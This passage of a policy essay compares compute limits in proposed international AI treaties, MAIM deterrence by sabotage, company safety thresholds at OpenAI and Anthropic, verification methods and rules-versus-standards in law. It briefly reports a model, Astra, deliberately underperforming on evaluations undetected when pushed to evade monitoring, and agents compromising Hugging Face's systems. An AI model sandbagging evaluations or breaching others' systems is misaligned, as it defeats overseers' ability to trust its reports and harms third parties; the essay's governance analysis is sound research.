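A state could not easily escape the limits by leaving the treaty. It would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its larger groups of chips, and other states could still take action against it afterwards. By contrast, Russia was free to build the missiles banned by the INF Treaty once that treaty ended. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and point out that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear weapons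 programme despite sanctions.

### From 10²⁴ to 10²⁷

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which specify compute limits. Besides the MIRI draft, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. The highest compute threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest.

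| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Fastest unregulated group of chips (FLOP per second) | Time for that group to reach the banned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2 years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None given | None given | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ | 317 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ | 32 years |

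The last column is the banned total divided by the speed. By this measure, the proposals with the highest banned totals leave the widest margin between what an unregulated owner can do and what is forbidden. These proposals allow much larger models, so they can also leave larger groups of chips unregulated. An unregulated group in Aguirre's proposal could have the computing power of about 1,000 H100s, and inspectors would have a better chance of finding a group that size than one of 16.

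These proposals also use the same number for different purposes. A training run slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP brings extra duties in the EU. It would need a licence under Miotti's or Aguirre's proposal, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban it. The choice depends on how much compute the drafters think is dangerous, and MIRI's admission that nobody knows how much is dangerous applies to all of these proposals.

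Miotti and Aguirre would also limit the speed of licensed groups of chips, to 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 3.2 years at the lower limit and 116 days at the higher one. Like the breakout time in the Iran deal, this delay would give other states time to react if the owner stopped obeying the rules. The MIRI draft has no such cap on declared facilities. If a state expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the facility could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours at the chips' 16-bit top speed. The state would have broken the limit before anyone could respond, although that alone would not produce a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues address the objection that the breakout time is too short. They reply that destroying the world's AI chips would lengthen it but would give up the safe uses of existing models, and they rely instead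 on monitoring and the threat of enforcement.

### Adding up stages and sites

Developers normally train a model in stages. As with the test flights of Russia's 9M729 missile, each part can look lawful on its own when the whole is not. Suppose the initial training takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and two later stages take 1.5 × 10²⁴ and 1 × 10²⁴. Each stage is below 10²⁵, but the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵. The EU law counts the total, so the model is 5 percent over the threshold, whereas a limit of 10²⁵ on each training run would not apply to it.

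The MIRI draft is open to this problem. Its summary describes a restriction on total training compute, but the article that contains the ban refers to "any training run" above the limit and has no provision for adding successive runs together. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on an existing model would each respect the 10²³ limit but together use nine times that amount, a clear case of salami tactics. Drafters could solve the problem by limiting the total compute used to train a model after the agreement takes effect.

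The draft relies on its other limits to catch such a series. Inspectors would have to approve each of the ten runs, because each is above 10²², and they could refuse the second or third once they saw where the series was heading. Runs below 10²² need no approval, but the hardware limit still slows them. Sixteen chips need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, whether the owner does the work in one run or two hundred.

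Adding up compute also requires deciding which training belongs to the same model. This is fairly easy when one company carries out all the stages, and harder when several companies work on a model in turn. If three companies each add 30 percent of the original compute, none reaches the EU guidelines' one-third threshold, but the last version has had 1.9 times as much training compute as the first. The Commission could use the case-by-case test of a "significant change" to deal with such a chain, but this makes the result harder to predict.

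The same difficulty arises when a developer spreads its chips over several sites. The American rule on rented chips counts "linked" data centres together. The MIRI draft treats chips as one group if they are in the same place, if the connection between them carries more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to perform workloads together. Inspectors can measure location and connection speed. The third condition depends on what the chips are doing, and it covers separate sites with slower connections. The draft also forbids parties from splitting up groups of chips or rotating them between sites to avoid monitoring, and it restricts research into training methods that would work across scattered hardware.

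Drafters cannot foresee every way of dividing the work, so both the EU law and the MIRI draft let officials revise the numbers. In the draft, the head of the technical body can change the training limits or the 16-chip limit at once if delay would create a security risk. This is much faster than either the chip limits or the cruiser limit could be revised. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. But the United States and China each have a veto in the council, so either could block the new limit if it was benefiting from the old one.

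## AI triggers that rest on judgement

The draft treaties would use compute limits to determine when governments may act against a rival's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (March 2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project they consider too dangerous, which requires neither a treaty nor a numerical limit. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

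The trigger is a discretionary standard, because each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far. No state has openly adopted this policy. But AI companies already apply loosely worded thresholds to their own models, and their decisions in 2026 give some evidence of how such judgements work.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state has two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. The rival might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to develop weapons that nobody else can match, perhaps including a defence against nuclear missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no great power would wait to see which happens. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which a first strike would bring devastating retaliation.

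The responses form an escalation ladder, which is a kind of graduated response:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's parameters, quietly degrading its training or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

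The proposal assumes that large data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it. States could make the standoff safer by explaining their escalation ladders to each other, putting data centres far from cities, admitting inspectors and promising not to fortify their projects.

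The clearest trigger in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors without people. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which multiplies out to a million researchers. They note that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. They distinguish fully autonomous research from today's AI-assisted research, but there is no agreed way to measure when one becomes the other.

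They also describe a broader trigger, under which a state should expect sabotage if any rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk. As with snapback, one government's belief is enough, so the most fearful rival sets the limit on the project.

### Research that speeds up gradually

*Refining MAIM* (April 2025), an essay by MIRI's governance team, raised the objection about small steps. It lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the line that a rival must not cross. The rival must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to communicate the line clearly and monitor whether it has been crossed. A line drawn at autonomous research meets these conditions poorly because AI's contribution to research grows smoothly as models improve. A developer can therefore approach full autonomy in increments,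 none of which clearly justifies an attack.

Suppose AI multiplies a developer's research speed by 1.5, and this multiple grows by 10 percent a month. The multiple reaches 10 after 20 months, and no month looks very different from the one before. A rival might be able to estimate the multiple only to within a factor of 2, the uncertainty that the Reagan administration attributed to seismic estimates. If the rival's estimate were 5, the true multiple could be anywhere from 2.5 to 10, a range that the developer takes more than 14 months to cross.

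The word "fully" also leaves room for threshold-hugging. Suppose that AI systems do a share *a* of the research at 100 times human speed, that people do the rest at their usual pace, and that the two kinds of work happen one after the other. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *a*) + *a*/100].

| Share of research done by AI | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.2 |
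| 95% | 16.8 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

A developer that leaves a tenth of the work to people is not conducting fully autonomous research, yet it comes close to the tenfold speed-up that worries Hendrycks and colleagues. The table also partly supports their proposal, because the speed-up rises steeply as research nears full automation. Going from 99 to 100 percent doubles it, and a rival would be more likely to notice that than an ordinary month's progress. The growth that MIRI expects may therefore be less smooth at that stage, but a state that waited until then would have very little time to respond.

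MIRI considered drawing the line earlier, at the development of models capable of autonomous research. This would probably cover much ordinary commercial work, because a model that is better at programming is likely to be better at AI research too, whatever its developer intended. Developers can also extend a model's abilities after training by giving it better tools, and a foreign government would find these gains even harder to predict than the developers do.

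Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but needs a credible threat to obtain inspections. A state could learn some of what it needs through espionage instead. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. The stolen messages would show what staff believed about a model, but those beliefs might be wrong.

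Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast AI progress with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney writes that a state could increase its computing capacity and the size of its training runs slowly enough that no single jump would prompt its rival to intervene. If each run were 25 percent larger than the last, eleven increases would take the state from 10²⁶ FLOP to more than 10²⁷.

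An agreed compute limit would deal with this version, because one identifiable run would cross it. A limit on research autonomy would first need a way to measure autonomy. MIRI therefore recommended earlier lines based on chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power, and developed this approach in detail in its draft agreement.

### Deterrence by ambiguity

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics in September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that autonomous research is a usable line because a huge fleet of AI systems engineering its own successors would clearly justify disruption. They say most projections allow months to years between such research and superintelligence, which leaves time to act. The missile dispute gives some reason for doubt, because American officials did not publish a finding until six years after Russia's first tests. A few months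 may be enough time for a government to carry out a cyberattack but not to establish what its rival is doing.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line, because uncertainty can shape a rival's sense of risk. Their main example is the American power grid. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not precisely defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has brought down the grid.

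This example doesn't show how often attackers brought down similar grids whose owners had made a precise threat or none at all, which one would want to know before crediting the vague threat. Other explanations fit just as well. A government gains little from causing a blackout in peacetime, may fear conventional retaliation, and may prefer to save its access to the grid for a war. Even if the nuclear threat did deter attacks, a precise one might have worked equally well.

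A blackout is also a sudden event that everyone notices, whereas a rival might not know that autonomous research had begun. Cyberattacks too small to cause a blackout are already normal between states, as Delaney observes. The vague threat may therefore prevent a catastrophe without deterring the smaller intrusions that salami tactics rely on.

The example even counts against sabotage as a deterrent. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States declared it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. If such warnings protect the power grid, they should also discourage China from taking the third step on the MAIM ladder, attacking data centres and the power plants that supply them.

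Delaney offers an example of ambiguity that is closer to the AI problem because it involves repeated small acts. Nobody has specified what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would respond. This suggests that ambiguity can limit incursions, though it does not stop them all.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that when other communication fails, an early response can show a rival that it has crossed a line. Covert sabotage may be easy enough to use against every small step, but it may not convey any message. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which helps to hide an attack. A developer that blames a faulty chip learns nothing about a foreign government's limits. In reply to a related objection, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter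 even if nobody knows who is responsible. That may be true, but a government that wants to communicate its limit has to reveal itself and risk retaliation.

MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. The sample is small and informal, but it suggests that states could come to treat sabotage as a routine setback rather than a warning.

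Hendrycks and Khoja's legal comparison has a similar gap. They note that words such as "reasonable" constrain behaviour even though the law defines them loosely, and they describe tax law, which avoids such words, as unusually fragile. But a court can decide whether someone acted reasonably and enforce its decision. Under the minimal form of MAIM, the state that feels threatened would decide, and its rival could attack in return.

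Very high stakes could still make small steps easier to deter. Suppose the full series of ten steps does 1,000 units of harm instead of 10, because it ends in a rival's superintelligence. It would then be worth responding at the first step if the chance of the full series seemed higher than about 0.2 percent, compared with 22 percent in the original model. But a state that acted on such a small chance would have grounds to sabotage almost any advanced AI project, including harmless ones. MIRI asks why states do not already go beyond export controls and use threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Governments may not believe the stakes are so high, or they may fear a war just as much.

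Delaney gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. These are personal judgements, but they show how a threat can fail even when each step it depends on is more likely than not to succeed.

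### OpenAI's finding on Astra

When an AI company applies a safety threshold, it judges its own model and answers with its own safeguards. It accuses nobody, and no rival attacks it. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a level called Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things:

- Without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them.
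- Given only a general goal, devise a new kind of cyberattack against hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

The definition does not say how many systems count as "many" or how much protection makes a target "hardened".

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a then-unreleased model. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and monitored the rest. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first model at the Critical level.

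The company based this finding on several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

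OpenAI concluded from the evidence as a whole, not from any single score, that Astra met its definition. The expert trials it described covered one browser and one operating system, so it presumably had to judge that these were representative of many others.

The company took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a finding, and it began taking precautions before the finding. The governments in the missile and Iran cases were much slower. A standard that allows action on doubt can therefore work quickly, at least when a company is restricting its own work and does not have to prove a case against anyone. Some of OpenAI's pauses that summer were also a response to an incident in which its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

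OpenAI released Astra despite the finding. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes the stronger safeguards that accompanied the release. OpenAI had written the threshold, tested the model, and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. A commentary from the Michael Dukakis Institute credits the company with unusually good disclosure but points out that no outsider can say whether "Critical" matches any other developer's level.

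### Anthropic's estimate of its own pace

Anthropic, another American AI company, uses a threshold closer to the trigger for MAIM. The company asks whether AI could automate its research, and also whether AI has dramatically accelerated its progress, roughly doubling the pace. In the simple model above, research doubles in speed when AI does half the work, so the second test would detect a change long before full autonomy.

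Judging whether AI has doubled a developer's pace of progress requires an estimate of how fast the developer would have progressed without it. A developer whose models improve twice as fast as before may also have bought more chips, hired more researchers or had a good idea, and it cannot repeat the year without AI to measure AI's contribution. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 5 model had not crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration and was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers.

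Outsiders know most about Anthropic's judgement of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, examined that judgement in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

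The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so the survey could not distinguish sixteen people who put the chance at 45 percent from sixteen who put it at zero. Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR had no evidence that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but thought that the follow-up and the survey's wording could have encouraged lower estimates.

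METR also objected to treating full automation as the only danger. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research, progress could accelerate enormously. The 90 percent row in the table illustrates the same gap.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this view largely on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it did not, and it removed nothing from the review.

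### Checking a company's judgement from outside

A rival state could verify some of these findings. If a company claims that its model can break into a browser, an outside expert can run the exploit to check. OpenAI was reporting the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found to the software's maintainers, who could examine them.

Verifying that a model lacks a capability is much harder than verifying that it has one. A successful test shows only the minimum a model can do, just as a cruise missile's test flight shows only its minimum range. A poor result may mean that the model is weak, that the test is bad or that the model is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. A government could give a model the same kind of instruction before foreign inspectors arrived. Under MAIM,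 a state that wanted to avoid sabotage would need to prove that its AI systems were not yet doing research on their own.

Inspectors could ask for work records and interview researchers. But even with unpublished material and a cooperative company, METR needed other evidence, some of which came from the model's public release. A secret model used only inside a government laboratory would have no such public record.

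Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's data centre and report only whether it was building forbidden models, without revealing any secrets. They describe the idea as speculative. Both governments would have to agree on what the system should look for and then trust it. Counting chips is easier, but the same chips can run automated researchers or answer customers' questions, so a count would only put an upper limit on how much research a rival could be doing.

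Published ratings can also change for reasons other than a model's abilities. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had revised a risk judgement because it was less certain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A foreign government that saw only a higher rating could not tell whether the model had become more dangerous or the company had become less sure of its assessment.

Companies might also disclose less if other states used their findings as triggers. OpenAI could announce that it was unable to rule out a Critical rating, since the announcement led to security measures by OpenAI itself. If the same announcement gave China grounds to sabotage Astra, the company and the American government would have good reason to postpone the tests or keep the results secret.

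## Fixed limits and discretionary standards compared

In the cases so far, more exact limits did not bring faster responses. Only the first four rows of the table are agreements between states. The chip limits are one country's rules for companies, crossing the EU figure adds legal duties but is not prohibited, and OpenAI applies its threshold to its own models.

| Case | Limit | Way of measuring | Who could declare a breach | From first excess to formal response | Outcome |
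|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers, 1922 | 10,000 tons per ship | Owner's figures and foreign intelligence | Any party, with no legal effect | None; the powers revised the limits after 8 years | Navies built up to the limit, and some ships exceeded it |
| Nuclear tests, 1974 | 150 kilotons | Seismic waves, later also cables | Either party | Nobody confirmed an excess; Reagan reported a "likely violation" in 1987 | Stricter verification from 1990 |
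| Ground-launched missiles, 1987 | No ranges from 500 to 5,500 km | Tracking of test flights, plus evidence that two launchers fired the same missile | Either party | About 6 years to a finding, 10 to a declared material breach | American withdrawal in 2019 |
| Iran deal, 2015 | 202.8 kg of uranium, enriched to at most 3.67% | IAEA inspections | Any participant | 6 months to the dispute procedure, 6 years to snapback | UN sanctions returned, after inspectors had lost access |
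| AI chip exports, 2022 | Performance of 4,800 combined with a 600 GB/s link | Manufacturer's published figures | The Bureau of Industry and Security | No excess; new limits after 1 year | Nvidia designed new chips to fit |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer's own estimate | The European Commission | Developers must notify within 2 weeks | No developer is known to have stopped just short |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | A description without a number | Company tests and expert trials | OpenAI | 25 days from stated doubt to a finding | Release with stronger safeguards |

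IAEA inspectors measured Iran's uranium far more precisely than any navy could weigh a foreign cruiser, yet the E3 took more than six years to use snapback. The Bureau and OpenAI responded fastest, and both could act without anyone else's consent. Governments that responded to a treaty violation risked losing the treaty. These cases are weak evidence about limits in general, since they differ in many other ways and most drew attention because something went wrong.

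### Before the act or after it

Legal scholars have studied the same choice in domestic law. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats it mainly as a question of timing. Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a bright-line limit, before people act, while a court or official sets the content of a standard afterwards.

Rules usually take more effort to write, but standards take more effort to use, both for people deciding what they may do and for whoever judges them later. Suppose a precise limit takes 80 more hours to negotiate than a vague one, but saves 4 hours of advice and argument each time somebody plans an activity near the limit. The precise limit makes up for the extra negotiating time after 20 such occasions. Rules therefore suit conduct that recurs, and standards suit conduct that is rare or hard to foresee.

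By this reasoning, a tax code that applies to millions of people needs rules, while a treaty that governs one country's nuclear programme could manage with a standard. Limits on AI training fall in between. Only a few companies train the largest models, but they plan new runs all the time and have to book chips long in advance.

Kaplow adds that people follow a law more closely when they can easily find out how it applies to what they are planning. This helps threshold-huggers as much as those who want to comply. Nvidia, for example, could work out from the published rule exactly how much to slow the link on the A800.

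He also separates timing from detail. Both rules and standards can be simple or complicated, so it is unfair to call rules crude after comparing a simple rule with a detailed standard. When the H800 fell outside the first chip limits, the Bureau responded with a more detailed rule rather than a standard. But it wrote that rule only after Nvidia had found the gap, and revisions made this way always come too late to cover the first product that uses the gap.

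### When the parties judge each other

Kaplow's analysis includes an adjudicator who eventually applies the standard. Many agreements between states have none, so the parties judge one another.

In that setting, the best argument for a bright-line limit is that other governments can recognise a breach without trusting the accuser. When Iran passed the deal's uranium limit by 1.1 percent, the United States, Europe and Iran all accepted the IAEA's figure. A government seeking support for a response then doesn't have to establish the facts first.

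If a breach is visible, the other side can also keep demanding a remedy for many years. Koch and colleagues describe the radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement that limited missile defences. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one stood far inland. American officials had thought such a violation very unlikely because other countries would almost certainly see it. The Soviets built the radar anyway, apparently expecting a response they could tolerate. The United States insisted for more than six years that they dismantle it, and they eventually agreed.

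Of the four cases Koch and colleagues studied, the radar is the only one in which a violation ended peacefully. They doubt that the Soviet Union would have given way without the change of government that brought Gorbachev to power. They also doubt that American allies, who did not think the radar very serious, would have kept up the demand if they had been parties to the treaty.

Bright-line limits don't guarantee a prompt or united response to violations. The Treaty of Versailles restricted the German army to 100,000 men, but Britain and France disagreed through most of the 1920s about how to respond when Germany evaded the treaty's military clauses. The German government exploited their differences, and by 1927 both countries were tired of enforcing the clauses.

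The main attraction of a standard is that it can cover conduct nobody foresaw. A standard against "evading the purpose of the carrier limit" would have covered the *Ryūjō*, which Japan built just small enough not to count as a carrier. A similar standard in MIRI's draft treaty would cover a developer that split one large training run into ten smaller ones. With only a fixed limit, the other parties in each case would have to wait for an amendment.

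A party that applies a standard itself can apply it late, as the E3 did with "significant non-performance". It can also apply it selectively, objecting to an opponent's conduct but overlooking the same conduct by a friend, or invoke the standard in bad faith to escape an agreement it no longer wants. The other parties often cannot tell bad faith from honest disagreement. When the United States invoked snapback in 2020, the other Council members could dispute its status as a participant but not its judgement that Iran's breaches were significant.

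Each party to an agreement could also invoke a discretionary standard against the others. If a clause is broad enough to cover a rival's clever design, the rival could use it to challenge an ordinary one. Governments that expect this may prefer a narrow limit with known gaps.

### Standards in tax law

Tax codes rely heavily on detailed rules, and taxpayers find ways around them, but tax law also has standards. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that tax law is fragile because it avoids words such as "reasonable" is therefore only partly right.

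American courts developed several doctrines that let them ignore transactions satisfying the wording of the tax code but defeating its purpose. In 1995 the Treasury issued a general anti-abuse regulation for partnerships. In 2010 Congress wrote into the code one of the courts' doctrines, which denies tax benefits to transactions with no real economic effect apart from the tax saved. Officials turned to these broad standards because they had been closing loopholes one at a time, and taxpayers kept finding others.

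Britain goes further with a general anti-abuse rule, introduced in 2013, that lets the tax authority, HMRC, cancel the tax advantage from an arrangement if taking part in it was not a reasonable course of action. When HMRC thinks the rule may apply, it gets an opinion from an independent panel, as HMRC's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel* explains. HMRC then makes the decision.

The standard also applies before HMRC challenges a scheme. According to HMRC guidance (2021), taxpayers must remove any abusive advantage from their own tax returns even if HMRC has sent them no notice and the panel has given no opinion.

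The panel's published opinions make the standard easier to follow. In HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that it was not reasonable to enter into or carry out a scheme that used pairs of payments to disguise people's pay. HMRC tells readers to use the opinion to recognise other abusive schemes. Anyone planning a similar scheme now has a warning nearly as clear as a rule.

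American law gained precision the same way, over a much longer period. *Corporate Shams*, an analysis of corporate tax cases, finds that more than a century of judicial opinions together show roughly where legal planning turns into abuse. The statutory standard is still vague, but lawyers can compare a new scheme with hundreds of old ones.

Choi (2019), in *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law*, argues that the courts' traditional tests caused inconsistency and confusion. Judges were supposed to weigh many facts about a transaction but ignore the tax statute involved, and some considered the statute anyway. Other judges refuse to look beyond the statute's wording. Tax standards therefore have the problems that critics of vague treaty language would expect, even though professional judges apply them in a steady supply of cases.

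Tax law shows that a standard can restrain people who study the rules to get round them. But tax law has advantages that an arms control agreement usually lacks. Taxpayers cannot refuse a court's jurisdiction, and its decisions bind them. Judges also see enough cases to build up a body of examples. By contrast, participants in the Iran deal took claims of "significant non-performance" to the Security Council only twice in ten years, and neither occasion produced a ruling on what the phrase meant.

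Anti-abuse standards in tax law also mostly favor the government, which may disregard the form of a transaction even though the taxpayer is held to it. If a company buys back its own shares, the government may argue that the payment was really a dividend and tax it as one. A company that has paid a dividend normally cannot later claim that it was a share buyback. No state would give a rival that power over it in a treaty. If both sides had the power, each could dismiss the other's compliance as merely formal whenever it wanted a reason to stop complying itself.

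### What happened after small violations

Many treaties prescribe what should follow a violation, so one can check whether governments did it. One study does this for cases under the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and compares the responses with three models of treaty enforcement. The managerial model treats most violations as misunderstandings or practical failures and deals with them through consultation and help. The transformational model starts with modest obligations and expects members to accept stricter ones over time. The punitive model relies on penalties.

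The size of the violation largely determined whether members followed the treaty text. They took the prescribed steps after large violations, but after small ones they consulted and cooperated in every case, whatever the text said. The violator's identity mattered in all the cases, because the permanent members of the Security Council and their allies were effectively immune from punishment.

Two cases under the NPT illustrate the pattern. In 1991 inspectors found that Iraq had a large secret nuclear programme, and the IAEA's Board declared Iraq in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In 2004 South Korea admitted to small, undeclared experiments with enriched uranium and plutonium, which its officials called a technical violation. The Board expressed concern but did not report the country to the Council.

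Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States, Russia and Libya all missed the final deadline of 29 April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons. The other members agreed to let them continue destruction and report regularly rather than penalize them. Russia finished in 2017. Syria's use of chemical weapons, a much more serious violation, reached the Security Council, where Russia vetoed action against its ally.

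With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether states were treated leniently because their violations were small or because of who they were. South Korea is an American ally, and the United States and Russia are permanent members of the Security Council, so all three might have escaped punishment for larger violations too. Libya is a useful exception because it was neither a permanent member nor a close ally of one, but received the same lenient treatment over the deadline.

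If governments respond to small violations with consultations, a treaty's threat of severe penalties for those violations will not be credible. For example, a government that exceeded a limit in MIRI's draft by 1 percent could reasonably expect a milder reaction than the one threatened in the draft. A party using salami tactics relies on the same lenience, because it can expect a consultation after each step as long as the steps stay small.

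### Ten estimates near a limit

Governments may also hesitate because they are unsure whether a small excess is real. Suppose a party carries out ten training runs, each at 90 percent of a compute limit, and its rival estimates each run's compute once. The estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 20 percent of the true value.

Estimates for one run scatter around 0.90 of the limit with a standard deviation of 0.18. An estimate exceeds the limit when it is too high by at least 0.10, or 0.56 standard deviations, which happens about 29 percent of the time. The chance that all ten estimates stay below the limit is 0.71¹⁰, or about 3 percent. The average of the ten varies much less, with a standard deviation of 0.18/√10, or 0.057, so the limit is 1.76 standard deviations above 0.90.

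| Result | Party at 90% of the limit | Party at 110% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A single estimate exceeds the limit | 29% | 68% |
| At least one estimate in ten exceeds it | 97% | Almost 100% |
| The average of ten exceeds it | 4% | 92% |

A rival that treats any estimate above the limit as a breach will almost certainly accuse a party that has always complied. If it judges by the average of its estimates instead, it will rarely accuse a compliant party and will usually catch a violator.

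An average can hide one very large run among smaller ones. If a party trains nine models at 80 percent of the limit and one at 200 percent, its true average is 92 percent, and the estimated average will exceed the limit only about 10 percent of the time. The parties could also investigate any single estimate above 160 percent of the limit, which would catch the large run 84 percent of the time. Ten runs at 90 percent of the limit would trigger this second test by mistake only about once in 2,000 times.

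All of these figures assume that the errors are independent. But if the rival thinks the party's chips achieve 46 percent of their top speed when they achieve 40 percent, every estimate is 15 percent too high, on top of the random error. A party at 90 percent of the limit appears to be at 103.5 percent. The average of ten estimates exceeds the limit 73 percent of the time, and the average of a hundred exceeds it 97 percent of the time. More estimates make the rival more confident in the wrong answer, as with the seismic bias in Soviet test yields.

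If the rival assumes 34 percent instead, all its estimates are 15 percent too low. The chance of catching a party at 110 percent then falls from 92 percent to about 18 percent.

The remedy is to use methods that can't all be wrong for the same reason. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check AI computing:

- security features built into the chips
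- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

A false assumption about chip speed would distort an estimate based on power use, but it would not affect what an engineer tells an inspector. The methods that rely on people could start fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that parties could evade the technical methods until researchers have done much more work on them.

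Errors also matter more when the limit is small compared with the rest of a country's computing. Suppose inspectors can account for a country's use of 10²⁷ FLOP a year to within 1 percent. The unexplained remainder could be as large as 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the total at which MIRI's draft prohibits training, so a country could hide a banned run within it.

### Mixed designs and their openings

Drafters of an agreement have options besides a bare number or a vague phrase. They can put a margin around the number, add up small excesses, or divide the work of judging a breach. Each design solves a problem but gives a determined party something new to exploit.

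The parties can set a tolerance band as wide as the likely measurement error. In the example above, without a band, a party that wants no more than a 5 percent chance of a false accusation has to keep its runs at about 91 percent of the limit. If penalties begin only when the average exceeds 110 percent, it can train at 99.6 percent of the limit with the same risk.

A band probably does less harm in a limit on training compute than in a limit that a small excess could defeat. Baker and colleagues note that, all else being equal, small differences in compute tend to go with small differences in a model's performance, which is partly why they avoid giving a precise threshold for "large-scale" computing. But a party that accepts some risk can treat 110 percent as the real limit, where the average has an even chance of staying inside the band. The parties can discourage this by requiring an explanation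 for every excess within the band, though someone then has to judge whether the explanations are honest.

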